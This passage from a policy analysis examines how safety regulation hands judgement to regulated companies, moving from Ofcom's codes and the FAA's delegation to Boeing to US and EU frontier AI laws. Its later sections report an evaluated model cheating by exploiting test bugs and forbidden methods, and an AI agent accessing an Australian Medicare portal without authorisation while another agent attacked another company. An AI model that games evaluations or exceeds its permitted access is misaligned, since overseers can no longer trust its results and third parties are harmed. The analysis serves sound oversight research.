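The first codes, on illegal content, came into force in March 2025, and codes on protecting children followed in July. Campaigners soon complained that section 49 had made the codes the most that platforms were required to do. The Online Safety Act Network, a group that includes some of those who first argued for the duty of care, objected that a platform could identify a danger in its own risk assessment, find no measure against it in the code, and do nothing about it. Under a plain duty to take proportionate measures, the platform would have had to devise a measure itself.

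Suppose a platform discovers that one of its features helps strangers find and contact children, but the code recommends safeguards only for other features. The platform now has written evidence of the risk, yet the law protects it if it does nothing, even if its engineers know of a fix that Ofcom has never heard of.

Ofcom answered that the first codes were a foundation that it would add to as evidence accumulated. It has good reason to want evidence, since it must be able to defend the cost of every measure it recommends. In June 2025 it consulted on further measures, including protections for livestreaming and wider use of automated detection, and planned to finalise them in 2026. HSF Kramer's *Online Safety Act illegal harms codes of practice is now in force* reports that draft codes on the extra duties of certain designated services were also due by early 2026.

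That reply deals with gaps that Ofcom knows about and has time to fill. It does less for a danger that appears between editions of a code, and the delay matters more when technology changes quickly. Ofcom also gets much of the evidence it needs from platforms that have tried a measure voluntarily, and platforms have less reason to do that when the existing code already protects them.

Ofcom could avoid the ceiling by adding an open-ended requirement to deal with any other serious risk the platform finds. The platform would then have to decide what else was needed, and Ofcom would have to decide whether it had done enough. Section 49 would protect platforms less, because they could not be sure they had done everything required. Legislators who want to remove discretion over mitigation will therefore find it hard to cover unforeseen dangers as well. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose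 AI, which developers can follow to show compliance with the AI Act, faces a similar trade-off.

Ofcom's early penalties mostly concerned failures that were easy to establish. In October 2025 it fined the message board 4chan £20,000 for not answering requests for its risk assessment and other information. Checking whether a platform has sent in a document requires little judgement. Later that year Ofcom fined a pornography company £1 million for lacking adequate age checks.

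In January 2026, Ofcom opened an investigation into the social network X, whose users had been using its AI system, Grok, to produce sexualised images of real people. Ofcom set out to examine, among other things, whether X had properly assessed the risks before changing its service, an assessment that the Act leaves to the platform.

### Boeing employees acting for the regulator

American aviation law lets the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorise people outside the agency to do some of its certification work. The agency has never had enough specialists to examine every part of every aircraft. Since 2009 it has authorised Boeing as an organisation, which allows selected Boeing employees to decide on the FAA's behalf whether parts of a design meet the agency's safety standards. Boeing pays these employees and manages their careers.

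In March 2017 the FAA certified the first of the 737 MAX family, the latest version of an airliner from the 1960s. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In both crashes, software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) repeatedly pushed the nose down after a sensor wrongly indicated that the aircraft was climbing too steeply. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) reconstructs how the FAA came to approve the design.

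The first choice was which risks to examine. The FAA examines new functions more closely than familiar ones. In 2013 Boeing staff discussed how presenting MCAS as new might mean more certification work and pilot training. They decided to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, and a Boeing employee with authority to act for the FAA agreed. Boeing had a commercial reason to avoid extra training because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training.

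Boeing also had discretion in applying a threshold. US safety standards are strictest for failures that could be catastrophic, and the manufacturer proposes how to classify each failure. Boeing put an unwanted activation of MCAS in a lower category, assuming that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within about four seconds. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic. The committee found that some of the employees who represented the FAA knew about this test and did not tell the agency. The lower classification made it easier to justify a design that relied on one sensor at a time.

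As with the German banks, each category had fixed consequences, but Boeing judged which category applied. Its engineers may have believed their assumption, which was standard in the industry, but they also had evidence against it that the regulator lacked.

In 2016, Boeing made the MCAS software more powerful and extended it to low speeds. Around the same time, its chief technical pilot asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the agency agreed. The FAA officials who decided on training did not know how much Boeing had expanded the system. They had legal authority over the final decision, but they based it on a description of MCAS that Boeing knew was out of date.

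In a 2016 internal survey of Boeing's authorised employees, 39 per cent of those who replied reported perceiving undue pressure. These employees are supposed to judge their colleagues' work as a government official would, even though they share the same managers and deadlines.

The FAA itself made some of the worst decisions. After the first crash, it estimated that without a fix the fleet might have about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime. It warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. So we can't conclude from this record that all would have gone well if officials had kept every decision for themselves.

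The committee's account is also contested. WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures for deadly 737 Max plane* notes that the committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, and Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says* reports that Republicans on the committee called it "partisan". In January 2020 a panel appointed by the transportation secretary had concluded that delegation was basically sound and that the FAA should improve rather than abandon it. The emails and test results are harder to dispute than the committee's judgement of the whole system.

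Investigators studied the MAX because it crashed. Manufacturers' employees had made a vast number of findings for the FAA over the preceding decades, during which flying became much safer, but nobody has examined those findings as carefully to see how often a company's interests shaped them. The record therefore shows that a manufacturer can regain the decisive judgement under detailed safety standards, and by what steps, but not how often this happens.

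Both cases may carry more weight than a single case usually does. Braithwaite and colleagues chose nursing homes partly because frail residents seemed the people least likely to gain power from regulation, so a success there would count for more. A failure in aviation has some of the same value, because the regulator's decades of experience, agreed units and long record of accidents should have made it hard for a company to hide information from officials. A new AI agency would start with far fewer of these advantages.

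### Taking authority back, and returning some of it

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA now has to approve each employee a manufacturer selects to act on the FAA's behalf, and a manager who interferes with such an employee's duties can face a civil penalty. Manufacturers must disclose certain safety-critical information, including information about systems that can move an aircraft's controls without a command from the pilots. The FAA may not delegate its findings on critical design features until it has checked the assumptions about how people will behave.

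The last of these provisions addresses the four seconds. It moves one judgement, the one where a mistake did the most damage, from the manufacturer to the agency, and leaves most of the delegated work with the manufacturer. Somebody must still decide which features are critical, and the agency will often depend on the manufacturer to describe them.

Approving individual employees does less to change their incentives, because Boeing still pays them. In February 2024, an expert panel required by the same Act reported that Boeing had reorganised the unit in ways that gave managers fewer opportunities to interfere. The panel thought retaliation was still possible, for instance through decisions on pay and layoffs. The American reform has no equivalent of the central fund that paid Gujarat's auditors.

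The FAA also changed who makes a more routine decision, whether each finished aircraft matches the approved design and is safe to fly. It stopped letting Boeing issue these airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. In September 2025 it returned part of that authority, and Boeing and the FAA now issue the certificates in alternate weeks. This lets the FAA compare the faults Boeing's inspectors find with those its own inspectors find, a comparison that was missing from the MAX's certification. If Boeing's inspectors find fewer, the FAA will have a reason to investigate.

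## Who decides what under the frontier AI laws already passed

The FAA wrote detailed safety standards and let Boeing's employees apply them. American legislators have mostly done the opposite with frontier AI, letting each developer write its own safety framework and the state's attorney general sue a large developer that doesn't follow it. The European Union also has developers write frameworks, but its executive, the European Commission, can judge whether the frameworks are good enough.

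### One text in three states

California's SB 53 became law in September 2025 (full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). New York's legislature had passed a stricter bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, that June. It barred a large developer from releasing a model "if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". In *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, A&O Shearman thought this phrase would leave questions for later regulation or litigation.

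Governor Kathy Hochul wanted to replace the whole text of New York's RAISE Act with California's wording, almost verbatim, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). Legislators negotiated some stricter terms back in, and she signed the result on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repeals the ban on unreasonable risk.

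That ban would have relocated the decision about mitigation. The attorney general could have argued that a model's safeguards were too weak for release, even if the developer's own framework permitted it, and a judge would have had to decide, possibly before anyone was hurt. The amended act leaves that decision with the company.

Illinois followed with SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* says the law is modelled in significant part on the other two and is the first to require outside audits. The New York and Illinois laws both take effect on 1 January 2027, but Illinois doesn't require a framework or audit until 2028.

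The EU's *AI Act* (2024) calls developers of general-purpose models "providers" and puts its heaviest duties on those whose models pose "systemic risk". Independent experts drafted a code of practice that explains how to meet these duties, including a Safety and Security chapter on severe risks. The Commission published the code in July 2025. Most of the largest developers signed it, but Meta refused.

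| Decision point | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Legislature: over 10²⁶ operations, and revenue over $500 million for most duties | Same figures | Same figures | Legislature presumes coverage from 10²⁵; the Commission can add or release models |
| Which risks count | Legislature defines them; developer judges what is foreseeable | Same | Same | The code names four; provider must look for others |
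| Threshold | Developer | Developer | Developer | Provider, who must justify it; Commission can disagree |
| Test method | Developer | Developer | Developer | Provider, within the code's requirements; Commission can run its own tests |
| Whether mitigation is adequate | Developer | Developer | Developer; the auditor checks compliance only | Provider, then Commission |
| Exceptions | Developer redacts documents and may set another reasonable reporting schedule | Developer redacts; the state office must agree to another schedule | Developer redacts, including the audit report | Provider argues that its model poses no systemic risk; Commission decides |
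| Enforcement | Attorney general and court; up to $1 million per violation | Attorney general and court; up to $1 million, then $3 million | Same as New York | Commission, subject to the EU's courts; up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### What legislators fixed

The three states count the computing used in both the original training run and later training. If a developer uses 9.8 × 10²⁵ operations on the first run and another 0.5 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning, the total is 1.03 × 10²⁶, and the law covers its model. If the developer and its affiliates also took in more than $500 million the year before, it is a "large frontier developer" and must have a framework.

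A smaller company that trains an equally capable model has much lighter duties. It must publish basic facts about the model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. California and Illinois also require it to protect whistleblowers. Some of these duties may be hard to enforce because the main civil penalties in all three laws apply only to large developers.

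Legislators set the thresholds, so at this point the developer can decide only how to count its operations and whether to plan a training run that stops just short of a threshold. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by January 2027, and to aim for definitions that outsiders can verify. The legislature would have to enact any change, whereas in the EU the Commission can amend the threshold itself.

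The states define a catastrophic risk as a risk that a model will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must cause the harm in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user. A model that steals $900 million without hurting anyone falls outside the definition. The risk must also be "foreseeable and material", which the developer is the first to judge.

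All three laws define a reportable incident narrowly. Theft of a model's weights is a "critical safety incident" only if it "results in death or bodily injury", and loss of control counts only on the same condition. If an AI agent broke into another company's computers and nobody was hurt, the developer would usually have to report it only if the model had also deceived the developer to get around its monitoring. The deception would have to happen outside a test designed to provoke it, and in a way that showed "materially increased catastrophic risk". The developer makes that assessment, and officials might not know that the incident happened.

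Once an event qualifies, the laws set exact deadlines for reporting it. California allows 15 days from discovery, and New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. All three require a warning to the appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. In New York and Illinois, the 72 hours can also start when the developer learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. A developer there can't delay its report by putting off its own conclusion that an incident occurred, but a court may have to decide when the facts became sufficient.

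The EU code's reporting deadlines range from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious damage to health or property. Providers must report a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights, within five days, even if nobody has died.

The laws also fix the maximum fines, but not the fine in a particular case. The attorney general and the court must both judge how severe a violation was and how many violations there were. A developer that skips a promised test on four models might have committed one violation or four. California's maximum for a single violation, $1 million, is 0.2 per cent of the revenue threshold for a "large" developer. Its legislators had considered $10 million, according to a California Legislature analysis. Under Article 101 of the AI Act, a provider with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion could face a fine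 of up to €600 million.

### What the developer writes for itself

Under SB 53, a developer's framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects, including thresholds, mitigations, outside assessments, cybersecurity and the risks of using its models internally. The state requires the framework to cover thresholds, but they are those "used by the large frontier developer", so the developer decides what they are. This is close to what Dworkin calls strong discretion.

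Suppose two developers each build a model that could give substantial help with a biological weapon to someone with a biology degree, but not to a novice. Developer A's framework requires extra safeguards for any model that would help a trained biologist. Developer B's requires them only for a model that could guide a novice through the whole process. If both companies release their models without the safeguards, the attorney general can sue A for breaking its framework but has no such claim against B, because B set itself a lower standard.

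None of the state laws requires a particular test or specifies how much effort testers must make. A large developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results, and how much it involved outside evaluators. Its framework must also describe how it uses "third parties to assess the potential for catastrophic risks". A developer might argue that it can meet this requirement by stating that it seldom uses them.

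The laws require a developer's framework to cover "reviewing assessments and adequacy of mitigations as part of the decision to deploy". The developer must have a process for deciding whether its safeguards are enough, but no official has to agree with the decision. California's legislature wrote in its findings that safety would depend in part on developers "taking due care", but the findings impose no duty.

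States have some ways to challenge a vague or incomplete framework. Each attorney general can seek a penalty if a developer fails to publish a "compliant document", so a developer can't just omit thresholds. New York's version, codified in the New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026), requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject. This should make it easier to object to a framework that covers mitigation in one vague sentence, though a court would have to decide how much detail is enough.

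The ban on materially misleading statements may allow a deeper challenge. If a developer claims that its model poses little catastrophic risk, a court might have to examine the evidence for that claim. The laws exempt statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances, so the court would again be judging reasonableness. A developer can reduce this legal risk by making fewer or weaker claims about its model's safety.

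The developer may also change the framework at any time without anyone's approval, but it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. For example, a company's framework might forbid the release of a model that scores above 60 on a weapons test. If a new model scores 65, the company could raise the limit to 70 on 1 March, release the model on 2 March, and wait until 31 March to publish and explain the new limit. It would still have to publish a summary of the test results by the day of release, and a court might find it misleading to leave the old limit on the website.

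In Schauer's example of a restaurant that bans dogs, the rule binds the waiter only because he can't change it, however appealing the dog. A safety framework similarly restrains staff who have no authority to amend it, and publicity may make their superiors reluctant to do so. But the company as a whole can amend the framework, so for the company it is closer to a rule of thumb, though the company must explain any changes.

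### Who decides when "every three months" is too often

SB 53 requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. A company may use a powerful model in its own research for months before releasing it. According to the California Legislature analysis, late amendments removed these assessments from public disclosure, so the confidential summaries will be the state's main source of information about internal models.

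They are due every three months "or pursuant to another reasonable schedule specified by the large frontier developer". The developer can therefore choose a different schedule, as long as it is reasonable and the developer communicates it to the office in writing.

If a developer starts using a new model internally in January and assesses it that month, the state should by default receive a summary by about the end of March. If the developer had chosen an annual schedule that ends in December, the state might wait 11 months. The office could object that a year is too long for a fast-moving technology, but this provision gives it no power to reject the schedule. The attorney general would have to persuade a court that the schedule was unreasonable.

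| State | Who proposes another schedule | Whose agreement is necessary |
|---|---|---|
| California | Developer | Nobody's, if the schedule is reasonable |
| New York | Developer | The state office's |
| Illinois | Developer | Probably the state agency's |

New York changed "specified by" to "requested by" and required that the schedule be "agreed upon by the office". If the office refuses, the three-month default continues. Illinois kept California's "specified" but ended the sentence with "with written updates, as appropriate and agreed upon by the Agency". Grammatically, the agency's agreement could apply to the whole schedule or only to the updates. The first reading seems more likely, since it would be odd to let an agency veto an update.

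A strict three-month deadline would still leave the developer a choice about what to send. The developer must summarise any assessment, but its own framework largely determines how often it assesses its internal models. If it has made no assessment that quarter, it may have nothing to summarise. To get regular information, a legislator would need to set the timing of both the assessments and the reports.

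New York's office may gain more influence over time. It sits within the Department of Financial Services, developers pay for it, and it can issue regulations to implement the act. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* presents this rulemaking power as one of the main improvements on California's law. The act specifically allows the office to consider additional reporting and publication requirements. Setting a maximum acceptable risk would be harder, because the statute refers to the developer's own thresholds.

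The same act forbids a large developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the office's costs. The statement need only identify the company, its addresses, its main owners and its contacts. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day. Although the filing requirement resembles a licence, the act gives the office no power to refuse a statement because a model is unsafe.

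### Europe lets the provider go first

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The article doesn't quantify any of these duties. The code of practice turns them into a procedure but leaves most of the judgements within it to the provider.

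A provider that signs the code must consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must also search for other systemic risks. For each risk, the provider defines tiers, usually by what the model can do, and explains why a model in a given tier would be acceptable. It must leave a safety margin and may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable.

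The provider then gives its framework and a report on the model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The Commission can demand documents, test the model itself or appoint experts to do so. If it has serious concerns, it can request further safeguards or tell the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It has been able to fine providers under Article 101 since August 2026.

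Under the code's own terms, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. In Britain, by contrast, a platform that takes the measures recommended in Ofcom's codes has met its duty. The Commission could find that a European provider's tiers permit too much risk even if the provider followed every step of the code. A provider that doesn't sign must show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission also assesses.

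Suppose a provider writes that it will release a model if it estimates the yearly chance of a catastrophe at less than 1 in 1,000. An official might think the limit should be 1 in 10,000. Neither the Act nor the code contains a figure to settle the dispute. The Commission would have to argue that the higher risk breaches the duty to mitigate, and the provider could challenge the decision in court. Compared with SB 53, the European scheme adds a decision-maker with real authority over whether mitigation is adequate, but it leaves the provider's first decision largely intact. In Davis's terms, it mostly structures and checks the provider's discretion.

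In practice the provider may keep more of that discretion than this suggests. The Commission will usually see a threshold after the provider has written it and selected the supporting evidence. Officials who lack the staff to run their own tests may find it easier to ask for a better explanation than to reject the conclusion. The power to test models directly is therefore at least as important as the power to fine.

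Article 56 also lets the Commission impose common rules for carrying out the duties if providers and experts had failed to finish a code by 2 August 2025, or if the AI Office found the code inadequate. It would use an implementing act, a form of secondary legislation that representatives of the member states vote on. Those rules could settle details that the code leaves open, such as a test method, without a new law from the European Parliament.

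The Commission accepted the code as adequate in August 2025, so it hasn't used this power. The wording is less clear on whether it could still do so if it changed its mind. The threat may matter anyway, because providers that helped shape the code had reason to accept demanding terms if the Commission would otherwise write them. European standards bodies may eventually define more of what the duties require, because the Act presumes that a provider complies if it follows an official harmonised standard. Technical committees would then make some of the choices that providers now make.

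### An audit of "substantial compliance"

California's legislators considered outside audits before Illinois required them. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required annual third-party audits, starting in 2030, of whether developers followed their own safety protocols. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said the delay was meant to give the young auditing industry time to grow. The enacted law does not require these audits.

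The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from January 2028. The auditor reports whether the developer "has substantially complied" with the section on frameworks, explains any material deviations and assesses the company's internal controls. That section requires the developer, among other things, to follow its own framework, so the auditor will check whether the company did what it promised.

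Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as part of a broader move away from relying on developers' own accounts. That seems right for compliance. In the example of the two developers, the auditor could catch A's failure to apply its safeguards, which might otherwise have gone unnoticed. But the auditor would have no reason to fault B for its weaker threshold, because the audit checks compliance and leaves the developer to decide what is adequate.

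The auditor must also decide what "substantially" means. Suppose a developer kept 48 of the 50 commitments in its framework, but filed one staff training record late and skipped a biological weapons test before releasing a model. An auditor who counts commitments will find 96 per cent compliance, while one who considers the purpose of the missed test might conclude that the developer had not substantially complied. The act requires an explanation of material deviations, which should reveal the missed test, but it has no rule for weighing one commitment against another.

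The auditor may see everything "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted documents, but the developer may impose security measures, such as a ban on taking notes or copies away. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. Even the attorney general gets access to the report "with redactions", although the act's public-records exemption implies that officials may sometimes hold an unredacted copy. If the state wanted to question the auditor's judgement, it might not have the evidence the auditor relied on.

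Illinois adopted some of the protections that economists tested on Gujarat's pollution auditors, but not others. The developer can't make payment depend on the result, and neither party may have a financial interest in the other. But the developer still chooses the auditor and can hire a more lenient one next year. Nobody assigns auditors at random, pays them from a central fund or repeats part of their work. Gujarat gives a reason to worry about this, because auditors chosen by the plants there reported false readings. An AI auditor may have more to lose, because its lead auditor signs a report that journalists and rival firms will read, whereas most of the false readings in Gujarat received little public attention.

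### California's voluntary verifiers

California returned to auditing in September 2026 with two laws. The version of SB 813 reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set up a system for designating independent verification organisations by January 2028. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive.

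An organisation that wants to be designated as a verifier must tell the agency which "benchmarks, technologies, metrics, and methodologies" it proposes to use. The agency decides whether the organisation is competent and independent enough, and develops procedures for suspending or ending a designation. This relocates discretion further, but only if a developer asks for an assessment. The act does not require anyone to hire a verifier, and the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework".

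According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, an earlier version would have created a state commission to write minimum standards for compliance with California law and advanced standards based on emerging best practice. Under the enacted law, the agency instead develops criteria for verifiers and convenes working groups to help identify standards. The groups must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

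A developer can choose between verifiers that use different tests and may prefer one whose methods suit its models. Verifiers may charge market rates but can't accept a fee that depends on the result, so their incentive to please customers resembles the one in Illinois. The agency could counter this incentive by demanding rigorous methods before it designates a verifier. It would then set part of the standard through its decisions on applications, even though the legislature removed the commission meant to do this openly.

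If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit under a standard identified through this process would also be "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The developer may therefore offer the audit as evidence of reasonable care, much as it could cite industry custom.

### What developers write when the content is theirs

The quality of safety frameworks matters more when the law lets developers decide what goes in them. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025) scored 12 published frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in older safety-critical industries. The criteria covered how a company identifies risks, analyses and evaluates them, responds to them, and governs the process.

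The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. Almost none of the companies set a numerical limit on the risk they would tolerate, specified what capabilities would make them pause development, or searched systematically for unknown risks. So the frameworks were weakest on some of the choices that the state laws leave to developers.

The researchers also found that a framework combining the best existing practice on each criterion, whichever company it came from, would have scored 52 per cent. The American laws require developers to describe how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices", but even a developer that copied the best of its competitors on every point would have met only about half of what the researchers looked for.

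These scores measure what companies wrote, which may differ from what they did. A company might have strict internal rules that it doesn't publish, or an impressive framework that its staff ignore. Different criteria would also have produced different percentages. A numerical risk limit, for example, may be less useful for AI than for aviation, where engineers have long records of failures. The study is stronger evidence about what the frameworks leave open than about how dangerous the companies' practices are.

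It also came too early to show the laws' effects, since SB 53 did not apply until January 2026. If someone scores the frameworks again on the same criteria after the New York and Illinois laws have been in force for a while, higher scores would suggest that compulsory publication is improving the frameworks. Lower scores could mean that lawyers have been removing commitments the companies might not be able to keep.

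### Flexibility and the company's own promise

The main argument for this design is developers' knowledge. They have the models, the test results and most of the people who understand them, and they can revise a threshold as soon as they learn it was wrong. New York's office, by contrast, has yet to start work. If legislators had written a particular biological weapons test into law in 2025, companies might now have to run a test that every new model passes or that no longer measures anything useful. Schuett and colleagues gave similar reasons for starting with principles and writing rules later.

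Publication also lets officials and competitors learn from the frameworks. A state that compares several frameworks, the incidents that follow and the companies' reasons for changing their thresholds will be better placed to write a binding standard. SB 53 also turns voluntary promises into duties with penalties. Before it, a company that ignored its own framework might have faced bad publicity or perhaps a claim that it had deceived customers, but no law specifically required it to follow that framework.

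The weakness of relying on developers to fill in the content of these laws is that a company takes on more legal risk by promising more. "We will not release a model that scores above 60" is easy to enforce, unlike "We will apply appropriate safeguards." A careful lawyer would therefore recommend the second wording, since the laws give the company nothing in return for the first. This incentive to be vague may have only a modest effect, because the maximum penalties are small and a company may still want precise commitments to reassure customers, recruits and investors.

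Legislators could make the promises in developers' safety frameworks easier to check by requiring each framework to contain a numerical threshold, a named test and a stated response, while leaving the developer to choose all three. The state would not need to know the right numbers, but a developer could still set thresholds so high that its models never reached them. Preventing that requires giving someone outside the company the authority to reject a threshold, as the European Commission has.

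Negligence law still applies in all three states, because each act leaves a developer's duties under other law intact. An injured person could argue that developer B's threshold was unreasonable even though B had followed its framework perfectly, and developer A's broken promise might serve as evidence against it. The New York and Illinois acts specify that they create no private right to sue, so a plaintiff there would need an ordinary negligence claim. The court hearing such a claim would be the first outsider with authority to decide whether the safeguards were adequate.

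## How decisions to test, report and stop were made in 2026

California's was the only one of the three state laws in force during 2026, and it leaves most judgements about safety to the developer. Disputes still arose over how capable a model was, whom a company should tell when its AI agents broke into other people's computers, and whether a model should stay on the market. An independent evaluator and the US commerce secretary made some of the most important decisions, though neither had a role under California's law. The state's attorney general went to court under much older laws.

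### A time horizon of 11 hours, or 71, or more than 270

In June 2026 METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, tried to measure what OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could do (METR, 2026). METR's main measure is the 50 per cent time horizon, which is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time.

The result depended on how the evaluators scored cheating, because the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment, or uses a method the task forbids, instead of solving the problem.

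| How METR treated cheating | Best estimate | 95 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

An invented example shows why the estimates differ so much. A model attempts ten long tasks, solves four, cheats on four and fails two. Its success rate is 40 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 67 per cent if the testers drop the four tasks it cheated on, and 80 per cent if cheating counts as success. Tasks of that length are therefore beyond the model's 50 per cent horizon under the first scoring rule and within it under the other two.

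Suppose a regulator had required extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 40 hours. The requirement would not have applied to GPT-5.6 Sol under METR's usual scoring method, but it would have applied under either of the others. Even with an exact threshold in the rule, whoever chose the scoring method would have decided whether the model needed extra safeguards.

The regulator could write the convention into the standard, making the choice once for every model, but each option has side effects. If cheating counts as failure, a model that breaks the rules more often gets a lower score and lighter obligations, even though a tendency to break rules is itself a reason for concern. If cheating counts as success, the model gets credit for work it may be unable to do. Excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of METR's most informative long tasks, which is why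 the range in the middle row extends to more than five years of full-time work.

Even with a fixed convention, somebody would still have to spot the cheating. In the example with ten tasks, testers who catch only two of the four attempts will record a success rate of 60 per cent instead of 40, and the model will cross the threshold. A cautious regulator might apply its limit to the top of the range instead of the best estimate. Under METR's usual method the top of the range was 40 hours, so the outcome would have depended on rounding.

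METR called none of the three numbers robust. It concluded that the model was not far beyond the existing state of the art in software and research tasks, and that it did not reach the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It based these conclusions on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores, which OpenAI had supplied. This was probably better than applying a threshold to one of those numbers, but it was still expert judgement, based partly on the developer's evidence and made against a threshold the developer had written.

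OpenAI also had to approve what METR published. It gave METR access to the model's unedited reasoning and told it about incidents inside the company, under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff to approve the text. METR understood this review to be a check for confidential material and says the review changed none of its conclusions. But it also said that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and it told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

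### The same games under two set-ups

Cheating made METR's results less clear, but a test's set-up can change its results greatly even without cheating. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games with no instructions, so the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. The same model played the same games under two set-ups, which isolates the effect of the set-up well, although the games don't test for danger.

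ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model scored 62.7 per cent under the Standard set-up and 99.9 per cent under the Provider Adapter. The Standard set-up is the same for every company's models and lets the model carry forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one turn to the next and compress long conversations so that earlier work stays available.

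| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

If a safety standard set a threshold of 90 per cent, Astra would stay below it at every level of effort in the first column and exceed it at every level in the second. Even within the Standard set-up, the score varies by 45 points depending on the level of effort, and more effort doesn't always raise it, since the model scored higher with no reasoning effort than with a little.

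OpenAI had complained about the original set-up in July. It argued in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the settings explained GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores. ARC Prize now reports both kinds of result, with labels, because they measure different things. The Standard set-up compares models on equal terms, while the adapter shows how well a model does with the tools its maker built for it.

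Those labels are easy to omit. A widely repeated comparison set Astra's 99.9 per cent against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, although the first figure came from the adapter and the second from the Standard set-up. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that TNW's launch coverage made the same mistake.

In this case the developer wanted a high score. Under a safety threshold it would want a low one, and would probably argue instead that the plain set-up was fair and neutral. A regulator that did not specify the set-up would give developers the kind of influence German banks had when they estimated their own default rates. It could instead require the set-up that customers will use, or take the highest score from a list of approved set-ups. Either would take the choice away from the developer, provided the regulator kept the list current as companies changed their tools,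 which an agency without good engineers would struggle to do.

### The 84 days before Australia heard

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent looking up public medical spending accessed files without authorisation on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) describes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese as deeply disappointed by the delay. OpenAI said its models had taken actions it did not intend, and that it had found no evidence of access to patient records.

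The fullest timeline is in *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) by Bot Mutiny, a minor outlet that drew on the Guardian, TechCrunch and OpenAI's account. According to this timeline, OpenAI discovered the activity in mid-August while reviewing earlier training and testing. It had begun the review after a more serious incident in July, when its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI said it had meant to send the agencies a detailed account after completing its investigation, and that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

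So for about the first eight weeks of the 84 days, OpenAI apparently didn't know, and for nearly four more it knew and was still investigating. A reporting deadline affects only the second period. If OpenAI made the discovery on 15 August, a 72-hour deadline would have expired on 18 August, 23 days before the email went out, and California's 15-day deadline would have expired on 30 August, 11 days before the email.

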